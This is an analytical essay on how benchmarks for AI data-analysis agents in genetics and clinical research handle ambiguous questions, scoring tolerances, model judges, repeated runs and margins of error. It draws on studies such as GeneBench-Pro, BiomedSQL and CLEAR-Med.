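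The agent has to work out the corrections itself. A separate file gives earlier, untreated cholesterol levels for 100 attendees, so the agent can estimate the drugs' effect. To correct for attendance, it can give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely came. For example, if people with certain characteristics had a one-in-four chance of attending, each one who attended counts as four invitees. The agent must also discard two variants with faulty data. The table shows some of Li and Ho's ablations.

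| Analysis | Effect per copy (mg/dL) | Average LDL (mg/dL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended analysis | 9.96 | 123.09 | Pass |
| Statin correction without self-reported statin use | 9.86 | 123.36 | Pass |
| Statin correction without age, sex and body mass index | 10.27 | 123.36 | Pass |
| No correction for attendance | 8.28 | 129.65 | Fail |
| Raw laboratory values, no corrections | 4.56 | 110.48 | Fail |
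| No adjustment for age, sex, body mass index and ancestry in the final step | 10.63 | 123.09 | Fail |

The tolerances are 0.40 for the effect and 1.00 for the average. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, passed on 42.4% of its attempts.

The last row is debatable. The prompt does not mention adjusting for age or ancestry, but geneticists normally do, and most would probably accept that leaving it out is a mistake. However, Li and Ho simulated an effect of 10.8, and the rejected analysis came closer to that value than the reference answer did. They score against the result of the intended analysis because chance variation prevents any analysis from recovering the exact simulated value. That is reasonable, but the score is fair only if the intended analysis is the only sound one.

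A similar doubt applies to one of the faulty variants, which fails a standard quality test with a p-value of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, just under Li and Ho's cutoff of 10⁻⁶. An analyst who used 10⁻⁷ would keep this variant and name it as the answer. Li and Ho's own design rules require nearby reasonable cutoffs to give the same result, and this example seems to break that rule.

### What outside reviewers found

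By June 2026 OpenAI had a larger and harder version, *GeneBench-Pro*. Li and Ho (2026) withdrew three of the original problems because of fatal flaws, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29, for a total of 129. Eleven outside experts reviewed 82 of them. The reviewers could see the full solutions, so they did not attempt the problems independently, but they still found a variety of faults.

Some flaws were in the wording. One problem asked about the activation of a cancer gene, and the builders meant activation caused by a structural rearrangement of the DNA. They specified this in their private notes but not in the agent's materials, so an agent could reasonably have counted tumours that merely had extra copies of the gene. Li and Ho added "SV-driven" (SV stands for structural variant) to the definition. The scoring for a problem about mixed ancestry required the agent to assign each stretch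 of DNA to one population, although an analyst could defensibly use the probabilities instead, so Li and Ho changed the scoring to accept both. In another problem, the reference answer was wrong because the builders' code did not correctly implement the standard method that the problem was supposed to test.

In April, Li and Ho had reported that ablations showed that each original problem had a single defensible answer. The three withdrawals suggest that ablations are not enough. Ablations cover only the alternatives that the builders think of, and outside experts think of others. The 47 problems without outside review may contain similar faults.

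Li and Ho argue that this problem is worse for question sets built on real data. At every step of a long analysis, a competent agent might make a defensible choice that the builders overlooked. If the chance of this is *q* at each of *k* steps, an agent that never makes a real mistake will pass only (1 − *q*)^*k* of the time. With *q* = 10%, that is 73% for three steps, 53% for six and 25% for thirteen. The test would look difficult, and longer problems would look harder, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. Pass rates in the original GeneBench also fell as the number of decision points rose. Li and Ho can attribute this to real difficulty only to the extent that their checks removed the overlooked alternatives. Simulation helps because they can adjust the data until reasonable choices give the same answer.

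OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) warns of the opposite fault, where the answer barely changes with the choice of method, so an agent can make fundamental errors and still pass.

The prompts in GeneBench-Pro are short. In a problem on screening for an inherited disease, the agent has to estimate the carrier frequency among all potential partners on a list, only some of whom have test results, and report probabilities instead of percentages. The prompt does not explain how to estimate the frequency for the untested partners. Li and Ho also tell the agent in every prompt that the data came from a real experiment and that the quality of its reasoning will affect its grade. Both statements are false and are presumably meant to discourage shortcuts.

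GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time in the June evaluation. OpenAI reported in its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1%.

### Terms that experts read in one way

Some questions that look vague to outsiders have only one reasonable reading for experts. *BiomedSQL* (Koretsky, Willey and colleagues, 2025) asks agents which genetic variants are "significantly associated" with a disease. In much of medicine, a result is significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no real association, is below 0.05. Geneticists who search the whole genome use 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by roughly a million tests. The Alzheimer's table in BiomedSQL has 21.1 million rows. If no variant had any effect, a cutoff of 0.05 would still return about a million of them, while the stricter cutoff would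 return about one. No competent geneticist would choose 0.05 here, so the question doesn't need to state a threshold.

"Approved" works in a similar way. The database has a column that marks drugs as approved, but a drug may be approved for a different disease. An expert would check whether it is approved for the disease in question.

A domain expert wrote reference queries for 40 seed questions, and two other analysts reviewed them. A program then substituted other diseases, genes and variants to produce about 68,000 questions. This saves expert time but also copies any mistake, so an ambiguity in one seed question would appear in 1,700 questions on average.

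Koretsky and colleagues also had two expert analysts write their own queries for a representative sample of the questions. The experts' queries returned the reference result 90% of the time, and 95% of their written answers were correct. The best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got about 58% of the results right with a single query, and a multi-step system the researchers built got 62.6% right. Newer models may well do better.

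The expert baseline also helps check the questions themselves. Experts reached the reference result in 90% of cases, so most of the questions probably have one expert reading. The remaining 10% could be slips or second readings, and Koretsky and colleagues acknowledge that their reference queries are not the only valid ones. A tester with such a baseline should look into every disagreement before treating 90% as the limit of human ability.

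Unstated conventions explain only part of the models' difficulty. When the researchers told OpenAI's o3-mini the thresholds, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 57.5%. When they also gave it sample rows and example queries, queries that lacked a necessary threshold fell from 61 to 29, and queries with a wrong one fell from 36 to 4. But errors in choosing or joining tables, already the most common kind, rose from 114 to 121.

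Some conventions are less settled than 5 × 10⁻⁸. Koretsky and colleagues use a threshold of 2.95 × 10⁻⁶ for a method that combines data on genetics and gene activity to look for likely causes of disease. This is 0.05 divided by about 17,000 tests, so an analyst who counted the tests differently would get a different threshold. A question that relies on this threshold should state it. Question writers can safely leave a convention unstated only if independent experts apply it without being told.

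### How much should the question settle?

A fully specified question is fair, but it removes some of the decisions an analyst would normally make. In a hospital, the analyst would often have to decide how to handle the four patients without scans. OpenAI wants GeneBench-Pro to test this general kind of judgement, such as recognising which questions the data can support and when an early result should change the plan. A question that settles everything in advance cannot measure these skills. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced 100 laboratory tasks in November 2026, similarly suggests that tests built on charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations.

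The argument for precise wording is that a vague question with one reference answer rewards agents for guessing what its author meant. Cyrillus Tan, a geneticist who reviewed problems for GeneBench-Pro, observed that wording can greatly affect which analyses seem permissible.

Both sides have a point, but much of the dispute can be settled by asking whether the agent could work out the missing detail itself. An agent can discover from the data that people with high cholesterol were more likely to attend, and it can know from genetics that "significantly" implies a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, so leaving these details out tests its judgement. It can't learn from the registry whether the doctor wants 60% or 66.7%, and has to guess if it can't ask. Testers should therefore define the target completely and leave the method to the agent, which is roughly what Li and Ho do.

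A question with a fixed target gives no credit for helping to choose the target, which analysts often do. A good analyst might, for example, warn the doctor that 66.7% could overstate the drug's benefit. The simulated problems are also unusually tidy, because the builders make sure that the prompt or the data rule out all but one answer. Real data often support several analyses, and a careful analyst would then report the range of results. Li and Ho acknowledge that their problems do not reproduce the gaps in documentation and other irregularities of real studies. A high score shows that an agent can find a single defensible answer, but it is weak evidence that the agent would notice when the data support more than one.

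### Paired and unanswerable questions

Testers can make questions both fair and realistic by writing each one in two versions, one precise and one vague, with the same data. The easiest way is to write the precise version first and then delete elements. Without the sentence about missing scans, the EGFR question has two answers. Without the phrase about receiving the drug as well, it has all three again. The precise version shows whether the agent can do the analysis. If it can, a lower score on the vague version must come largely from the missing detail. Deleting one element at a time shows which details matter most.

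The vague version needs its own scoring rule. The tester should list every defensible reading with its answer, in this case 48%, 60% and 66.7%. An agent that replies "66.7%, leaving out four patients who had no scan" has given the doctor a useful reply, and so has one that asks which patients to include. A bare "66.7%" is less useful because the doctor cannot tell which patients it includes. A reply of 72% is wrong on every listed reading, though the tester should check whether it reflects a defensible reading missing from the list.

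Question pairs can also test technical terms, with one version stating the definition and the other using only the term. If an agent succeeds with "p below 5 × 10⁻⁸" but fails with "significantly associated", it probably doesn't know the convention or doesn't apply it. If it fails with both, the problem is something else, perhaps its choice of table. The original and corrected versions of an ambiguous question also make a pair, with little extra work. For example, the cancer-gene problem exists with and without "SV-driven", and its builders know exactly which misreading the shorter version allows.

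Some questions should be unanswerable from the data. If the registry doesn't record smoking, an agent asked for the response rate among patients who never smoked should reply that it cannot tell. This differs from a question whose answer is zero or an empty table, where the data are sufficient to show that no record qualifies. Unanswerable questions are hardest when the data include something that looks like a substitute, such as a column that records whether a patient received advice on smoking. An agent that treats everyone without such advice as a non-smoker will produce a percentage that looks plausible but doesn't answer the question.

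Unanswerable questions need the same checks as the others. A second expert should try to answer them, because the missing fact may turn up in a doctor's free-text notes. It also helps to ask the same question about two copies of the registry, one with a smoking column and one without, so that an agent can't tell from the wording whether the question is answerable. Perhaps one question in ten should be unanswerable, and the tester should report the score on these separately. Otherwise an agent that often declines to answer could gain on these questions what it loses on the rest, and its overall accuracy would hide how often it declines questions it should answer.

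## Scoring numbers, queries, code and plots

Even a question with one defensible answer needs a rule for deciding whether a reply matches it. Agents return numbers, database queries, code and plots, and each can contain errors that a poorly designed rule will miss.

### Numbers and tolerances

An agent that replies "60%" when the reference answer is 60.0% should receive credit, so testers set a tolerance. An *absolute* tolerance accepts a reply *x* within a fixed distance *a* of the reference answer *r* (|*x* − *r*| ≤ *a*), while a *relative* tolerance accepts a reply within a fraction *b* of the reference answer (|*x* − *r*| ≤ *b*|*r*|).

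The reference answer to the EGFR question is 60%. A relative tolerance of 10% allows 6 percentage points either way, so it accepts 54% to 66% and rejects 66.7%, the answer an agent gets by leaving out the patients without scans. An absolute tolerance of 10 percentage points accepts 50% to 70%, which includes 66.7% even though the agent used the wrong denominator. "Within 10%" could mean either rule, so testers should say which they used.

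The relative rule only just rejects the wrong answer here. If three patients had missed their scans instead of four, the wrong answer would be 24/37, or 64.9%, and it would pass. A safer tolerance is well below the distance to the nearest wrong answer that the ablations produce. In this example, that distance is 6.7 points and rounding accounts for less than one point, so a tolerance of one point would be enough.

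With a relative tolerance, the error allowed for the same result can also depend on how the question is worded. If 98% of patients survived, a 5% relative tolerance lets an agent be off by 4.9 percentage points when asked for the survival rate, but by only 0.1 points when asked for the death rate, which is 2%.

Testers often use different rules for different types of answer. Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, did this for CLEAR-Med, an agent that queries records of newborns whose brains received too little oxygen around birth. They accepted counts and percentages within 5% of the reference answer, differences between percentages within 2 points, and odds ratios within 10%. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups.)

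Varying the rule makes sense, but some of these tolerances seem too loose. A count has an exact answer, yet if the right count were 400 infants, an agent that lost 20 of them in a faulty join would still pass. For an odds ratio of 1.05, the rule accepts replies from 0.945 to 1.155, and those below 1 put the effect in the wrong direction. Adding RWE-bench's rule that the reply must be on the same side of 1 as the right answer would catch these wrong-direction replies.

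### Queries

A tester can compare the text of the agent's query with the reference query, or run both and compare the results. Comparing text works badly. If the reference query selects trials with `enrolment > 500`, an agent may write `enrolment >= 501`, which is equivalent because enrolment is a whole number. An agent that writes `enrolment >= 500` is wrong, although its text is closer to the reference.

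In BiomedSQL, Koretsky and colleagues compared the results of the agent's query with those of a reference query, so any correct way of writing the query gets credit. For queries that return rows, they checked whether both found the same set of rows, and for calculations they compared the numbers.

When only results are compared, a wrong query can pass by luck. For example, `enrolment >= 500` returns the same result as the correct `enrolment > 500` if no trial in the table enrolled exactly 500 patients. The tester can catch this by running both queries on a second copy of the table with a few such trials added, much as TrialAgentBench reruns an agent's code on new data. Comparing results as sets also ignores row order and duplicates, so a question that asks for a ranking needs a further check.

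Exact matching gives no credit to a query that finds all ten correct trials and two extra ones. The Jaccard index is more lenient. It divides the number of rows that appear in both the query's result and the reference by the number that appear in either, so this query would score 10/12, or 83%. On BiomedSQL, Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.1% on exact matches and 62.4% on the Jaccard index. The 4.3-point difference comes entirely from queries that failed exact matching, and their average Jaccard index was only about 10%. Most of these failures were evidently not near misses, though even a slightly wrong count presumably gets no credit under either measure.

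When a model judge graded Gemini 3 Pro's written answers instead, 81.8% passed. Some of those answers may have been correct despite an imperfect query, for example if the extra rows did not matter. The model may also have answered some questions without relying on the database, or the grading may have been too lenient. To test whether an agent can query a database, testers should use the lower figure.

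### Code

The easiest test of code is whether it runs, but code that runs can still give a wrong answer. *Text2Vis* (Rahman, Laskar and colleagues, 2025) gave models small tables and asked for a short answer and the code for a chart. GPT-4o's code ran 87% of the time, but its answer was right only 42% of the time, and 26% of its replies had both a right answer and an acceptable chart. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, has a similar problem, as none of the queries it got wrong in BiomedSQL had a syntax error.

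Checking that an agent finished every step is only slightly better. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten common bioinformatics tasks, such as finding genetic variants. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, but the model judge that graded the runs had instructions to put evidence of completion ahead of numerical accuracy. GPT-5.2 completed more than 90% of the steps, but when it repeated the tasks up to four times, the lists in its results, such as genes, had an average Jaccard index of only 0.43 between runs. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because only four of the ten tasks have an output that a tester can simply pass or fail. Even so, a biologist who ran the analysis once would not know how much the next result might differ.

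It is better to score what the code produces, including the intermediate files. *BixBench3* (2026) does this for whole published studies in computational biology. It compares a table of measurements with the published one by multiplying three scores between 0 and 1. Two measure how well the rows and the columns match, with penalties for missing and extra entries, and the third measures how closely the values agree. A table that scores 0.95 for rows, 0.95 for columns and 0.90 for values gets 0.81, just above the pass mark of 0.80.

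The pass mark is 0.80. Experts rated how much the discrepancies in a sample of files mattered, and 0.80 was the average score of files whose discrepancies did not change the main interpretation. Basing the pass mark on expert judgement is a good idea, but an average is an odd choice, because some files the experts found acceptable must score below it and fail.

### Plots

A plot can contain the wrong data, or it can show the right data badly. Testers check plots in three ways.

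Graders can compare the plotted values with a reference table. This catches a wrong denominator or a missing year, but not overlapping labels or an axis that exaggerates a small change.

Graders can also check the code that draws a plot. *From Charts to Code* (2025) runs the agent's program and inspects the figure object, where plotting software such as Matplotlib stores the parts of a chart. It compares eight features with those of the reference chart. The check is repeatable, but Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChartJudgeBench* that different programs can draw equivalent charts, while a small change in the code can cause a severe visual error.

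Finally, a model judge can look at the image. *AIDABench* (2026) uses one judge for correctness and another for readability. The correctness judge receives a list of specific requirements and must fail any that it cannot confirm from the chart. *DSAgentBench* (2026) first checks that the script runs and that the image files are not empty, and only then uses GPT-4o to judge whether the chart shows the intended variables, axes and trends.

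*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark of 260 chart tasks based on real problems from spreadsheet and data-science forums. In 80 of them, the agent receives an image of a chart, a new dataset and a list of changes, and has to write code for an updated chart. Half the score comes from comparing the plotted table with a reference table, using exact matching for text and a tolerance for numbers. The other half comes from a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which applies a detailed marking scheme written by experts.

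Gemini 3 Pro did best on these 80 tasks, with 51.4%, while people scored between 82% and 88% depending on the plotting software. The people graded each other, so the comparison is approximate, and newer models would probably do better. The two halves of the score often differed widely. With the plotting library Plotly.js, Gemini 3 Pro got 70.0% for data but only 29.5% from the judge, which averages to 49.8%. An agent that always plotted perfect data in unreadable charts and one that drew beautiful charts of the wrong data would both get a similar average, but the second would be much more dangerous in a hospital. Testers should therefore report the two scores separately and require the data to be right before giving credit for appearance.

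### When a model judge is acceptable

A program should score whatever it can, because it applies the same rule every time. A model judge is acceptable for qualities that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether a chart is readable or an explanation matches the result, if the testers have compared its scores with people's scores on similar outputs. *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyze microscope images, ranks agents only on measures that a program can compute. It reports the judge's score separately, along with how well the judge agreed with people.

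Simply counting how often a judge and a person agree is misleading when most outputs are good. Suppose each accepts 80% of the charts and they agree on 85% of them. If they decided independently, they would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In Text2Vis, the average kappa between the judge and people was 0.78. For DV-World, Meng and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, and found 0.821 between the judge and experts. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.903, which is a realistic ceiling for any judge.

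Some studies report a correlation instead. Koretsky and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between their judge's grades and experts' grades on 100 answers. This is weaker evidence, because a judge that always graded one grade too high would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

A model that compares charts well can still be too lenient when it judges one chart at a time. In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu and colleagues tested 26 models as judges of charts. Gemini 3 Pro picked the better of two charts 95.0% of the time, with a pick counted as correct only if it stayed the same after the charts swapped places. When it had to accept or reject a single edited chart, it accepted 95.1% of the good ones but rejected only 64.0% of the flawed ones. For charts meant to reproduce an original, it rejected 57.9% of the flawed ones.

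Such leniency raises scores and narrows the differences between agents. Suppose 60% of one agent's charts are good and 30% of another's. A judge that accepts 95.1% of good charts and 36.0% of bad ones, the rates for edited charts, would accept 71.5% of the first agent's charts (0.60 × 95.1% + 0.40 × 36.0%) and 53.7% of the second's. The measured gap would be about 18 points instead of 30. Meng and colleagues' judge may have done better because it followed a detailed marking scheme, but the two studies also used different models and charts. Testers should plant some known errors among the outputs and report how many the judge catches.

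### Repeated runs and the margin of error

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many studies for running each task only once and notes that few report how many runs they used. Running each question several times helps, but the additional answers can easily lead to overconfidence.

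For the CLEAR-Med evaluation, from September 2026, Dehkalani and colleagues wrote 25 questions about a table of 532 infants with roughly 1,300 columns, and asked each question five times. The agent got 83 of its 125 replies right, or 66.4%. ChatGPT, which had no database tools and received a table as text, got 15 right, or 12.0%.

Treating the 125 replies as independent gives a standard error of √(0.664 × 0.336/125), or 4.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 75%. This understates the uncertainty, because replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The agent was right every time on the five counting questions and both odds-ratio questions, but only 30% of the time on the six questions that compared groups. If an agent always gave the same reply to the same question, asking five times would provide no more information than asking once.

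Dehkalani and colleagues therefore resampled whole questions, a method called a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 25 questions at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and includes all five replies to each. It calculates the accuracy, repeats the draw many times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This gave an interval of 48.0% to 83.2%, more than twice as wide as the first. By this measure, the 125 replies contained about as much information as 28 independent ones.

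The wider interval is the right one for anyone who wants to know how the agent would do on other questions of this kind. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate this aim from measuring performance on a fixed set of questions. More runs can make the score on the same 25 questions as precise as the tester likes, but a hospital cares about the questions its staff will ask next. If a tester asks *M* questions *K* times each, the variance of the average score is

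(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*M*

where *B* is the variance between questions in the agent's chance of success, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. The table uses those values for several designs.

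| Design | Replies | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 questions, asked once | 25 | ±20 points |
| 25 questions, asked five times | 125 | ±13 points |
| 25 questions, asked any number of times | Unlimited | At least ±11 points |
| 125 questions, asked once | 125 | ±9 points |

For the same number of replies, asking more questions is better than repeating the same ones. CLEAR-Med's margin of error was about 18 points, close to what a single run of 25 questions would give, so the repeats did little to narrow it. At 66% accuracy, a margin of 5 points would take about 340 questions, each asked once.

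The usual methods also make intervals too narrow for small question sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and both methods did worse on smaller sets. CLEAR-Med's interval may therefore still be somewhat too narrow. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. If an agent gets ten out of ten right, the standard interval has zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Scores for single question types deserve even less confidence, such as CLEAR-Med's 100% on odds ratios, which is based on two questions.

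Twenty-five questions can still be enough to detect a large difference. Both systems answered the same questions, so Dehkalani and colleagues could compare them question by question, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. The agent clearly did better than ChatGPT without tools, by 54.4 points (interval 36.8 to 72.0). But it also had a description of the database and a different prompt, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. The team had used errors on these questions to correct the prompt and some of the reference answers, so the agent's 66.4% is probably optimistic, and a fair estimate would need new questions.

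Questions made from one template aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands the template will probably fail on all of them. BiomedSQL's 546 test questions come from 40 templates, but its published margins of error, about 4 points, are close to what 546 independent questions would give, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Testers can get more realistic intervals by resampling whole templates.

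### One success or success every time

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Two common measures are *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* succeed. If the agent answers a particular question correctly with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Over three runs, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time.

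Testers need to calculate both measures, at least one success and success on every run, for each question and then average them, because an agent's overall accuracy does not determine either one. For example, two agents can both be 50% accurate. The first always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, so it scores 50% on both measures however many times it runs. The second has an even chance on every question, so over five runs it scores 97% for at least one success and 3% for success on all five.

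An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail when it tries again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 office tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth in average accuracy, with 58.3%, but second in succeeding every time, with 46.9%. With a 58.3% chance on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so most of its successes must have come from tasks it could do reliably. The gap also appears in data analysis, where GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three runs on 54% of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), and all three times on 31%. EHR-ChatQA also reports both measures, over five runs.

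The measure that matters depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes, so one success may be enough. The doctor who asked about the EGFR patients cannot tell which answer is right if five runs give 60%, 66.7%, 60%, 48% and 60%, and choosing the most common one helps only if the agent is usually correct. Average accuracy is the relevant figure for a doctor who asks once, but success in all *k* runs matters more for a hospital that reruns the same report every month or has many staff asking the same question. Even when runs agree, they need to be checked against a reference answer, because an agent that always leaves out the patients without scans will always reply 66.7%.

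## How much accuracy changes with the wording of the question

A reworded question becomes vague if it loses a detail that the answer depends on, but not if its meaning stays the same. Studies of wording often mix these two kinds of change, and some compare questions that also differ in difficulty, so vagueness may not be the reason that accuracy is lower on one set of questions than on another.

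### Technical and business wording

The closest comparison for data analysis comes from SLEUTHBENCH, which plants patterns in public tables. Jia and colleagues wrote a technical and a business version of every question, with the same table and reference answer. For example, the business version of the inverted-U question asks which column has a "sweet spot". In September 2026 they reported results for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. With Python as their only tool, the six models answered 67.1% of the technical questions and 62.1% of the business questions correctly.

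This five-point gap combines two larger gaps in opposite directions. Data-quality questions are about what is wrong with a dataset, such as which column marks the corrupted rows. Feature questions are about how the columns affect the outcome. The table also shows the results when agents received precomputed statistics.

| Questions | Technical, Python only | Business, Python only | Technical, with statistics | Business, with statistics |
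|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | 80.7% | 86.8% | 81.1% | 86.8% |
| Features | 51.0% | 32.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| All | 67.1% | 62.1% | 76.4% | 76.9% |

When agents had only Python, business wording lowered accuracy by 18.2 points on feature questions but raised it by 6.1 points on data-quality questions. Part of the drop is explained by business versions that leave out detail. One technical question asks for two features whose combined effect is the opposite of each separate effect, another for a pair whose combination reverses the direction of one of them, and a third for a pair that has an extra positive effect together. The business version of all three is "Which pairs of features behave unexpectedly when considered together?" An agent that reports a different kind of unexpected pair gets no credit, even though its answer is defensible.

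Other business versions add a hint. In one technical question, the agent must identify which column an analyst should use to exclude problematic rows. The business version includes the fact that a yes-or-no column already marks some records for review, so the agent only has to find that column. The two versions of a question can therefore differ in missing details or added hints as well as vocabulary, and the average accuracy gap depends on how many of each the builders wrote.

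Five of the six models did worse with business wording, by 3 to 13 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol did 14 points better. The average drop across the six was 5.0 points, with a standard error of about 4, so there might be no gap with six other models. Each model answered each question only once under each condition, which adds to the uncertainty.

The precomputed statistics included correlations, outlier reports and fitted curves showing how each column, and some pairs of columns, related to the outcome. Across both wordings, they raised accuracy on feature questions from 41.9% to 68.0% and left accuracy on data-quality questions almost unchanged. The fair comparison for this 26-point gain is the 18-point wording gap on feature questions, because the overall wording gap of 5 points covers all the questions.

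On the business-worded feature questions, switching to technical wording raised accuracy from 32.8% to 51.0%, while keeping the business wording and adding the statistics raised it to 65.1%. The agents evidently had more trouble finding the patterns than understanding the vocabulary. The statistics also reduced the accuracy gap between the two wordings on feature questions from 18.2 to 5.7 points. Jia and colleagues suggest that a business question leaves the agent with more possible analyses to search through, and that the statistics narrow the search. If so, the drop in accuracy from loose wording depends on the agent's tools, and a gap measured with one harness may not apply to another.

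### A clearer prompt that made no difference

In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (May 2026), Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the data and the answer fixed. Their agents had to work out from a simulated supply chain's records which combinations of supplier and product had caused poor quality and lost sales. The researchers tested fifteen configurations, mostly pairs of the same model at low and high reasoning effort. They ran each one five times with a short prompt and five times with a prompt designed to be unambiguous.

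In this experiment, the difficulty of the data affected accuracy far more than the clarity of the prompt. The average Jaccard index was 0.409 with the short prompt and 0.394 with the clearer one, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.91). When the researchers kept the short prompt but used a simulation in which the quality problems left weaker traces, the average fell to 0.225.

This doesn't show that vagueness is harmless, because the short prompt may not have been vague. Some configurations got perfect scores, which Łabędzki and colleagues take as evidence that the task was not ambiguous. A longer prompt can't help much if it only specifies what the agent would have done anyway.

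The experiment could also have missed a real effect. The pooled test compared all 75 runs of one prompt with all 75 runs of the other without matching the configurations, whose average scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.875. Scores also varied considerably between repeated runs of the same prompt. For GPT-5.4 at low effort, the standard deviation between runs was typically about 70% of the average score. Three of the fifteen configurations showed a difference between the two prompts at p ≤ 0.05. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so the prompt may have mattered for some models.

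### Studies that compare different questions

*Expanding Public Access to Understanding Data* (Dulal, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, but from a weaker design. The team built a chatbot for India Policy Insights, a public dashboard with 122 health and social indicators for Indian districts and constituencies. The language model reads the user's request, chooses one of 13 ready-made functions and fills in details such as the indicator, place and year.

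The researchers tested 12 of the functions with ten general and ten specific prompts each. One general prompt, with no indicator or year, was "Who leads on average performance along the Tamil Nadu edge?" One specific prompt was a request for data on anaemia among women and stunting among children under five in the districts bordering Gujarat in 2016. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, called the right function for about 84% of the general prompts and 97% of the specific ones. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so for about 85% of the general prompts and 88% of the specific ones.

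The two models had about the same overall score on general prompts, and the larger model's advantage was on specific prompts. These scores don't support Dulal and colleagues' conclusion that the larger model handles vague requests more reliably. With 120 prompts of each kind, and assuming the prompts are independent, the larger model's 13-point gain from specific wording has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, and the smaller model's 3-point gain has a margin of about 9. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, at 10 points with a margin of about 11.

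The specific prompts were also not rewordings of the general ones, so the specific set may simply have been easier for GPT-4o. For two functions that combine several indicators, GPT-4o-mini did better on the general prompts (60% to 80%) than on the specific ones (20% to 40%). More detail therefore can't explain all the results, although ten prompts of each kind per function are too few to conclude much.

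The scoring could miss some errors caused by vague questions, because it measured whether the chatbot chose the right function, not whether the final answer matched what the user wanted. For example, when a request for districts within a certain distance leaves out the year, the system uses 2021. A user who had 2016 in mind would get the wrong figures even though the chatbot called the right function.

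In a second test in the same study, the researchers labelled prompts as harder when they included more conditions, yet GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90% on easy prompts to 95% on hard ones. The extra conditions added detail that probably made it clearer which function to call.

*If Only My CGM Could Speak* (Cui, Emami and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions about data from continuous glucose monitors, sensors worn by people with diabetes. The best models gave a value within 1% of the correct one for 94% of questions made from precise templates. On questions from users, the best score was 88%.

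The 1,710 user questions come from only 30 originals, which three people with diabetes supplied in interviews. Cui and colleagues varied the dates, times and thresholds and applied the questions to data from 19 patients. The 88% refers to only 1,197 of the questions, because the other 513, such as those about insulin doses, can't be answered from glucose readings alone. Judging by these counts, about 21 originals produced the 1,197. The 88% is therefore much less certain than the number of questions suggests, for the same reason as with the templates in BiomedSQL.

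The change in accuracy again depended on the model. GPT-5.2 scored 81% on the templates and 82% on the user questions, while the open model Llama 4 Maverick fell from 75% to 44%. These changes don't measure the effect of wording alone, because the users also asked about different things, such as daily patterns and rapid rises in glucose. Some of the fall may also come from the scoring. If the reference answer defines "this afternoon" as noon to 5 pm, an agent that reasonably chooses 1 pm to 6 pm loses the point.

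Two smaller experiments in the study each tested the agent on the same questions under two conditions. The agent normally begins by rewriting a question in precise terms, and removing this step lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 88% to 82%. In the other experiment, letting the agent ask a simulated user one clarifying question raised average accuracy from 85% to 89% on 63 questions for each of four patients. Both results suggest that unclear wording lowers accuracy by about five points. However, the rewriting step also tells the agent which glucose measures its software can calculate, so wording doesn't account for all of the six-point fall.

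### Ambiguous questions in a cardiac registry

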